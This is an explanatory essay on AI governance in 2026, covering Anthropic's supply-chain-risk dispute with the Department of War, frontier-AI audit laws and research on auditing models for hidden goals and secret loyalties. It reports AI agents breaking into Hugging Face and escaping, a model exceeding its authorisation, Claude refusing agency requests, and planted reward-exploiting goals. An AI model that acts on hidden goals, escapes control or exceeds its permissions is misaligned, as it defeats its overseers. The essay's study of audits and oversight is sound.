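American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a good relationship. The Department of War gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human. These bans existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

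In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the bans.

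Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He also defended each ban separately. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and the law has not yet adapted to AI that could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's AI is too unreliable for them. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to help make them more reliable.

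On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the military went on using Anthropic's models in the Iran war.

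### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. But she accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier.

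The second law, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington court upheld the designation under this law on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't use the old version forever. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, which did not include a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions.

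One designation is therefore void, while the other still lets the department keep Claude out of its contracts. Vincent reported in September that the department had almost finished moving its classified work off Anthropic (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

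### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers, that none had raised such concerns and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over it. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

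OpenAI said publicly in July that its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, OpenAI obtained both of the limits over which Anthropic lost its contracts, and a third.

OpenAI's limits may be weaker than they sound. A ban on "mass surveillance" that covered only illegal surveillance would still let the government buy location records. Or the limits may be much the same as Anthropic's, in which case the department objected mainly to Anthropic's public defiance, as Lin concluded. OpenAI's summary is too short to show which explanation is right.

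The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either use Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Neither side claimed that the department was planning either use, so they were arguing mainly about who sets the limits.

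### An unelected executive against an elected government

Hegseth said that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can replace a president, and Congress can ban the purchase of location records if Americans object to it. Amodei was not elected, and most of the directors who could dismiss him answer to a trust that chooses its own members. If he could use his company's terms of service to decide what an elected government may do, he would have the kind of power that makes owner control a risk.

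The military also has a practical complaint. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had expected the department to phone during an operation to ask for an exception to a ban. He also pointed to an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. But Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its two bans.

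The democratic argument supports the department's right to hire someone else, but it doesn't justify everything the government did, because refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. Anthropic could withhold only its own product, and had offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Under Hegseth's February announcement, a firm that sold office chairs to the army would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll, which has nothing to do with who directs the armed forces. The democratic argument would be stronger if Anthropic were the only company with good enough AI, since its refusal would then amount to a veto.

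The case for Anthropic is that if machines replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey a ruler, the engineers and executives who supply the AI would be among the few people still able to refuse. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for the dangers of concentrated power. A promise to stay within the law is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and a secret programme may never come before a judge.

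But Anthropic's refusal was a fragile check on the government. It depended on the convictions of a few people at one company, who could not have detected a violation. The department also needed only months to switch to other suppliers. The refusal did make the disagreement public, and the lawsuits revealed internal documents that the department had not shown even to Anthropic.

### How power moved to officials

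80,000 Hours warns that efforts to prevent extreme concentrations of power could backfire, and that people in authority might remove safeguards that inconvenience them. Government oversight of AI companies carries this danger, because officials who can stop a reckless chief executive can also overrule a cautious one.

The government barely reduced the owners' power in this case. Anthropic's founders still control the company and lost only their ability to supply the military on their own terms, while Hegseth gained a way to punish other companies that try to set terms. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but Henderson gave a similar warning in her dissent, writing that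 whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Officials who command AI systems can pose owner-control risk too. A defence secretary whom no court or legislature could restrain would be as dangerous as an unrestrained chief executive, and would already command an army. Hegseth is not in that position, since Lin struck down the broadest of his measures. But the dispute moved power over how the military may use AI from a company to an official, without putting new limits on that power.

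### Limits that would bind both

The military could buy AI from several suppliers, which would protect it well against a single company that withdraws its models or gives them a hidden loyalty. If five companies each supply a fifth of its systems, such a company affects only that fifth.

The arrangement gives the public less protection against a government that abuses its power, because officials need only one willing supplier. Suppose each of the five companies independently has an 80% chance of refusing an abusive order. All five would refuse only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If fear of being blacklisted lowered each company's chance of refusal to 50%, that figure would fall to about 3%. Having several suppliers therefore restrains a government only if the law protects companies that refuse.

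Legislatures and courts could also have more access to information about how the military uses AI. Hegseth had to notify congressional committees of the California designation, but his letters did not describe what milder measures the department had considered. The courts obtained more information but acted slowly. Lin's final ruling came almost six months after the blacklisting, by which time the department was already replacing Claude. The Washington court was also reluctant to interfere with military purchasing "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

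Congress and the courts may need their own AI to examine what a highly automated government is doing. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency, announced a deal to provide Claude to all three branches of government. After Trump's order, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal agencies. A legislature that relies on the executive for its AI could lose access to it during an investigation, so it would be safer with its own contracts.

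The third proposal is to build military AI that obeys the law even when its commander doesn't. Such a system would refuse to fire on a peaceful protest no matter who gave the order, which would restore some of the protection that soldiers provide when they disobey illegal orders.

Such a system could handle obvious crimes better than cases where the law is disputed. If Hegseth had told an AI system on 27 February to enforce his ban on doing business with Anthropic, it would have had no court ruling to follow. Lin found the ban unlawful six months later, while the Washington court upheld a narrower exclusion based on the same events. A workable system might refuse plainly criminal orders, comply with court rulings and leave other decisions to people. It would not address Amodei's worry about surveillance, because buying location records is legal.

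The September ruling could also discourage companies from training models to refuse illegal orders, since a company might be designated for doing so. The judges accepted the department's concern that lives might be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Congress could keep companies from being penalized for this training by requiring it for all military AI. An elected legislature would then set the limits, which would answer Hegseth's objection to unelected executives setting them. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

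### What the dispute says about autonomous AI

Nothing in the dispute suggests that Claude pursued a goal of its own. The government cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael's memo warned of hidden biases and backdoors, but any that Anthropic had planted would have served Anthropic. The government also conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

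Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons comes closer to autonomous-AI risk. A person who has to approve each attack can refuse an illegal order or stop a system that has chosen the wrong target. But an unreliable weapon can be dangerous without having a hidden goal, for example if it mistakes a bus for a tank while trying to follow its commander's orders.

Changing suppliers does little to reduce the danger from autonomous AI. The department's other suppliers include OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July while the department was still phasing out Claude. The military is safer from interference by Anthropic if the company can't see or alter Claude on military systems, but then the people who know the model best can't notice if it starts to misbehave. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, but after that they would have to detect any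 hidden goal themselves.

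## Audit laws as a remedy for both risks

Armies, hospitals and banks that buy an AI model can't easily tell whether it has a hidden goal. Independent auditors could look for one for all of them. In principle, the same audit could expose both a goal that an AI company's owner planted and one that arose by accident in training. If any single institution can deal with the risks of both concentrated private control and autonomous AI, it is most likely auditing.

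Several governments adopted rules for the most powerful models in 2025 and 2026. Illinois went furthest on audits. Its auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but none of the laws requires outsiders to search every powerful model for hidden goals.

### What the rules require

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The law's text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every year they must hire an outside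 auditor to check that they have complied, and publish the auditor's report with sensitive details removed. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as the first US law to require such audits.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, and California's SB 53 (2025) use much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as the Illinois law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither requires an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both with parts of the EU's AI Act as rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks.

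In September 2026 California began regulating AI auditors. SB 813 directs a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", as quoted by MLex (2026).

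The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and make a company restrict or withdraw the model.

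On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

| Rules | Who must comply | From when | Maximum penalty |
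|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | Ownership filings in January 2027, safety plans and audits in January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same group | January 2027 | The same |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Criteria due by January 2028 | Loss of recognition |
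| California AB 1405 | Auditors who do the work it covers | January 2029 | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | September 2026 | None |

The Illinois fines are tiny for these companies. The largest, $3 million, would pay for less than two hours of the computing power that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion $1.5 billion, 500 times the Illinois maximum. Only the attorney general can seek the Illinois penalties, and the act gives people harmed by a violation no right to sue.

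### Whose misconduct the laws cover

Illinois developers have to plan for catastrophic risks, so the definition of that term determines what an auditor will examine. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

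This definition fits autonomous-AI risk much better than owner-control risk. If a company's agents attack a power station on their own initiative, they act without human oversight. If the chief executive directs the same attack, a human is overseeing it, and the model is under its developer's control. Criminal law would still apply to the executive, but the company's safety plan wouldn't have to consider an attack like this beforehand.

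A secret loyalty could count if the company sold the model to an army, because the model would then evade its user's control. But a seizure of power that hurt few people and destroyed little property would fall below the threshold, even if every citizen lost the vote.

The definition is also narrow for autonomous AI. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. If the Illinois law had been in force, the only clause that might have required OpenAI to report the attack is one about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

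### Checking a plan or examining a model

An auditor in Illinois might confirm that a developer ran the tests it had promised. An alignment auditor would run her own tests on the model to look for goals that the developer had missed or planted. A company could follow its plan and pass the first audit but fail the second because its model has a hidden goal.

The state does require the plan to describe how the developer manages models that might get around oversight, and how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by insiders. Those protections could stop an engineer from planting a secret loyalty in a model, but they would do little to stop a chief executive who has the authority to approve the change.

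A draft of California's SB 813, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have gone further by also letting auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted version defines an audit only as a check on the internal controls that a developer needs to comply with state law.

The European Commission has the strongest power to inspect a model, and can request its source code. Most leading developers have also signed a code of practice under the AI Act. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as one of the tendencies to look for. Another systemic risk, harmful manipulation, could cover an owner who used a model to mislead voters, but the code has no category for a company head who plans to seize power. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026,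 so it has little record of using them against either danger.

### Internal models and the owner's orders

Most of the July attack came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A remedy that applies only once a model is sold would miss such a model, as well as the systems a company head might use in a coup. The EU's rules mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market, and exempt research and testing before then. Illinois law also covers internal use. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of their own assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The public can't obtain these summaries under freedom-of-information law.

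No law in the table requires anyone to examine what owners and executives tell their AI systems to do. The Illinois act requires developers to publish the restrictions they place on customers, but not any they place on their own managers. Some companies already have records that an auditor could use, such as the AI activity that Anthropic's automated monitors flag each week. A law could give an outside auditor every flagged record that involves a senior executive, and require the auditor to look for orders to, for example, hide information from the board or alter the next model's loyalties.

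Companies are unlikely to volunteer this information. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Almost none acknowledged the risk of power concentrating among those who control advanced AI. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private at the time.

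A duty to disclose might change how companies behave. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies that had to start publishing their greenhouse gas emissions then cut them by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. But emissions are much easier to count than attempts to gain power.

Illinois also collects information on who owns each developer. A privately held developer must name everyone with a stake of at least 5%, but a publicly traded one must name only those with at least 50%. If "interest" in the law means a share of the equity, Mark Zuckerberg's 13% of Meta would not appear, although he controls about 61% of the votes. Elon Musk's 42% of SpaceX would not appear either. Anthropic would have faced the 5% threshold if it had stayed private, but it went public six weeks before the filings begin. Asking for voting power instead of equity would close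 this gap in the law.

Audit laws also mostly exempt government projects. Illinois regulates only nongovernmental developers and excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, while the EU exempts military uses. A defence secretary who gained control of powerful AI would therefore not be audited under these laws.

### Employees who see something wrong

An employee may notice a plot or a misbehaving model long before an auditor does. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI's staff had seen an agent misbehave in a similar way.

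Illinois forbids developers to punish employees who work on serious safety incidents for telling the authorities or their superiors about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates. Directors and officers receive the reports every quarter, but anyone accused in a report does not receive it. This exception matters for owner-control risk because a chief executive would otherwise receive complaints about himself.

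The special whistleblower protection covers only staff responsible for safety incidents, and only when they report violations of the act or dangers that meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations. An engineer who discovered that the model favoured the company's owner on political questions would have no clear violation to report, unless the company had lied about it in its safety documents.

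Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. In New York, general labour law protects employees who report serious dangers to public health or safety. The White House accord has no legal force, so it can't protect anyone from being fired. These legal protections become less useful as companies replace staff with AI, because fewer people are left to notice and report problems.

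### How well audits find hidden goals

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a goal in a model and seeing whether others can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers. For example, the model had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

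Lamerton and Roger's attempts to find a secret political loyalty by questioning a model also failed when the auditor didn't know which politician it favoured. Both results suggest a law should give auditors access to the model's internals and training data. Illinois gives them access to whatever they reasonably need to check compliance, but that might not include either.

Human teams would struggle to examine every new model, so Anthropic also tested AI agents as auditors in 2025. A single agent found the same planted goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. AI agents have since become much more capable, but so have the models they would need to examine.

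Such experiments may make auditing look easier than it is. The investigators knew there was something to find, so they kept searching. A real auditor who finds nothing has to decide when to stop. The chocolate habit also appeared in ordinary conversations, while a loyalty that affects behavior only in a constitutional crisis might never appear during a test. Nobody has measured how often audits find dangerous goals that arose by accident, because there is no collection of models already known to have such goals.

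False alarms are another problem. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit catches 75% of such models but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 50 harmless ones and an average of 0.75 dangerous ones, so only about 1.5% of its alarms would be real. Each alarm would therefore need a second, more expensive examination, and a company losing money during the delay would press the auditor to clear the model.

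An owner can also cheat in ways an AI system usually can't, such as by showing the auditor a clean model and running a different one. Auditors could guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model they examined and later checking it against the model in use.

### Auditors and regulators who depend on the companies

In Illinois the developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. California's SB 813 also lets auditors accept market rates from the companies they assess. These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

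An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much this can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

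Illinois could copy the approach used in Gujarat by charging developers a fee and drawing auditors at random from California's list of recognised organisations. Rechecking the audits would be harder because a second auditor may not know how to test an AI system for hidden goals, whereas in Gujarat a second auditor could measure emissions from the same chimney.

Auditors may also hope for a job at the company they audit. An early version of California's AB 1405 barred them from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed the bill in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter written while the bill still contained the longer ban.

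An early draft of SB 813 might have encouraged regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that if someone had sued a developer over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. Developers would then have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The legislature dropped this presumption, along with a planned state commission on AI safety. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. The remaining agency must consult working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

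Amodei wants American AI regulation to resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. But the FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA relied on Boeing partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the agency's staff did. AI companies similarly know their systems better than their regulators do, and can pay much higher salaries than a government.

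Anthropic helped to pass the Illinois, New York and California transparency laws. The laws' heaviest duties don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so they give Anthropic little protection from start-ups. A critic might see Anthropic's support as a sign of capture because a large company can afford duties that would burden a small rival, but the revenue threshold weakens that argument. Omissions by a law's supporters are a more serious concern. Amodei proposes testing models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers, but his tests would not check whether a model serves the company's head. He proposes no such test even though he warns elsewhere in the same essay that companies can capture the state, as the East India Company did, and calls for more separation of power inside AI companies.

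### Remedies compared

Audits are one of several remedies that governments could use. The table compares their likely effects on the two risks.

| Remedy | Owner-control risk | Autonomous-AI risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Can expose a planted loyalty | Can expose an accidental goal | Help against both |
| Published model rules | Show whom the model should serve | Give testers a standard but don't reveal hidden goals | Help mainly against owner control |
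| Insider security | Makes secret changes harder for people | Makes secret changes harder for AI agents | Helps against both |
| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report an executive | Lets staff report a dangerous model | Helps against both while companies still have staff |
| Licensing | Restrains company heads but strengthens officials | Can keep an unsafe model off the market | Helps against autonomous AI but moves owner control to the state |
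| Wider access to capabilities | Reduces any one group's advantage | Lets more people run or build a dangerous system | Trades one risk against the other |
| Antitrust break-up | Reduces one owner's power | May intensify the race between developers | Trades one risk against the other |

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the rules they train their models to follow, so readers can check whether those rules forbid helping anyone, including the company, to seize power illegally. But Anthropic's document covers its main public models and doesn't fully apply to some specialised ones. An owner planning to misuse AI would probably choose a model outside the published rules, so an audit law should also cover internal models.

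Insider security works against both risks only if it also constrains a company's leaders. A company could require three people to approve any change to a model's training, but a chief executive who can dismiss all three can effectively get any change approved. The company could require one of the approvals to come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as an Anthropic trustee or a member of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee.

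Some kinds of wider access avoid most of the added danger. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted groups, such as Congress and auditors. That would help Congress examine a company's claims without putting a dangerous model on the internet. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The cluster would give researchers more computing power without requiring any company to hand over a model.

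### Few developers or many

Efforts to reduce the two risks conflict mainly over whether to have few or many developers. If a country has only one developer, there is no domestic race, and a government with 50 inspectors can send all of them to that company. But the head of the company has no rival with similar AI who could expose or resist him. With five developers, each head has less power, but each company has four competitors who might release a model first, and the government has only ten inspectors per company.

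The danger from autonomous AI might grow as more developers compete. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year. With five developers whose accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If competition makes each developer careless enough to double its own risk, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The true increase might be smaller, because developers train their models in similar ways and might all make the same mistake or all avoid it.

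Having more developers has a less straightforward effect on owner-control risk. Tom Davidson suggests that a tenth of a country's AI systems might be enough for a coup if the others did not resist. If so, replacing one developer with five equal ones would give five people a fifth of the systems each, enough for any of them to attempt a coup. Having several developers protects a country only if the others resist the attempt, which is much more likely if their models obey the law and their owners are not allies.

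A single developer might be hard to supervise, because a government that depended on it for tax revenue and military AI could hardly shut it down. 80,000 Hours also points out that competing to become a monopoly may be dangerous, because rivals who believe the winner will take everything have more reason to gamble on an unsafe model than rivals who expect to share the market.

### Breaking up a company

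A court could reduce an owner's power by splitting up the company, but American law makes this hard. A company that became a monopoly by selling better products has done nothing illegal, so the government has to prove that it excluded competitors unfairly. The use of frontier models is also spread among enough companies that the market is well below the regulators' threshold for high concentration.

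Antitrust litigation is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had broken the law, and in September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The government sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025. Both cases took about five years to reach these decisions, and AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

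Splitting an AI developer in two would also probably duplicate its model, because a court can divide the chips and the staff between the successor companies, but both would need the model. Either company could then lose control of its copy or let thieves steal it. If the original company's head had planted a secret loyalty in the model, both copies would have it. Auditors would therefore need to examine the model before the split.

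Separating different businesses involves less of a trade-off. If a court made SpaceX sell the social network X, Musk would lose control of a large platform for political news, but the number of companies racing to build frontier AI would stay the same. The court would still need legal grounds to order the sale.

### Can audits avoid the trade-off?

The reply is that governments can require audits and openness of every developer, however many there are, so they don't have to choose between one dangerous monopolist and many reckless competitors. Common rules would also reduce the pressure to race, because a company that skipped safety work would fail its audit instead of gaining a lead.

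The table uses the earlier numbers to give the yearly chance of at least one accident if audits catch half or four fifths of dangerous systems before they cause harm.

| Developers | No audits | Audits catch 50% | Audits catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a 1% risk | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Five, with a 1% risk each | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Five racing, with a 2% risk each | 9.6% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

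Five developers with good audits and no race are about as safe as one developer without audits. They are still riskier than one audited developer, but by one percentage point or less, which may be acceptable to avoid a monopoly. With weak audits and a race, the extra risk is over four points. The reply therefore depends on detection rates that nobody has yet shown for accidental goals, and on auditors with more access and independence than Illinois guarantees.

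But audits can't replace limits on ownership. They look for goals that a person or an AI has hidden, but many of an owner's advantages are open and legal. If Musk told an honest model to plan how SpaceX could gain more influence over the government, an alignment audit would find the model working as intended. Someone inside or outside the company would still need the authority to refuse the plan.

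## Who decides how fast AI is developed

Someone with the authority to refuse an owner's plan could also refuse to let the company train its next model. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said AI was advancing too fast for them to keep it safe. They disagreed about whether each company should set its own pace, the companies should agree on one, or governments should set one by law.

### Companies that slowed down alone

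In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition is reasonable if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But it makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

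OpenAI had close rivals too, but it paused several times after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks it halted the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). After another agent escaped in September, it said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

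Anthropic slowed its AI development in November, although no incident had prompted it to. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Dozens of engineers who had been improving the model's abilities moved to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will make up part of the delay.

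Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Because he controls most of Meta's votes, he can decide whether one of the world's largest AI developers slows down.

These cases show that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. But each company chose when to stop and when to start again, and none slowed any other company. OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*).

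### Requests for a joint decision

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone stopped.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the blogger Simon Willison described it soon afterwards. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as quoted by Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort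 to develop such tools. A limit on training would be of little use if nobody could tell whether a rival was keeping to it. The signatories did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

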